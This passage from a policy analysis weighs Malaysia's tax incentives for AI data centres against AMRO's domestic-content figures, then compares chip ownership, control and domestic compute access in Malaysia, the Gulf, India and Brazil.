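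The 30% figure is probably too high for AI data centres. Servers and network equipment make up about two-thirds of the cost of these centres, and Malaysia imports most of them. To reach 30%, nearly everything else would have to come from Malaysian companies, including cooling and power equipment that AMRO says is mostly foreign. The 70% figure for operating costs is more encouraging because it is mainly rent and utility bills. But some landlords are foreign, so part of the rent leaves the country as profit.

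AMRO does not estimate the total tax forgone. At Malaysia's standard corporate tax rate of 24%, a full allowance on RM1 billion of spending could save a company up to RM240 million. The government loses that revenue only if the company would have invested without the allowance.

AMRO counts cloud services sold abroad as a benefit because they are exports. But these sales conflict with a government's goal of having compute of its own, since chips serving a paying foreign customer can't serve a Malaysian university at the same time.

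### The four regions compared

| Region | Ownership of chips | Control | Domestic access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and its neighbours | Mostly foreign or undisclosed, with some local owners such as YTL Power | Hosts control permits and power; Washington licenses new chips for non-American buyers | No share reserved under Malaysia's main incentives; Singapore has a small public AI platform |
| Gulf | G42 and Humain, alongside American companies | Ruling families and state funds control sites; Washington controls chips through licences and the UAE's approved list | Governments can direct state-backed companies; no reserved share identified |
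| India | Indian providers for the public programme; Google, Meta and Reliance at the large campuses | State governments control land and many permits; no destination-based US licence | About 45,000 subsidised chips, many of them idle |
| Brazil | TikTok at Pecém; mostly tenants elsewhere | Brazil sets conditions for tax relief; Washington licenses chips for non-American buyers | 10% of capacity at sites that use Redata, once the rules are ready; a planned public supercomputer |

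India has the most secure legal position, but it has not yet found enough users for the chips it subsidises. The UAE has plenty of prospective customers, but G42's approval to import chips expires in April 2027.
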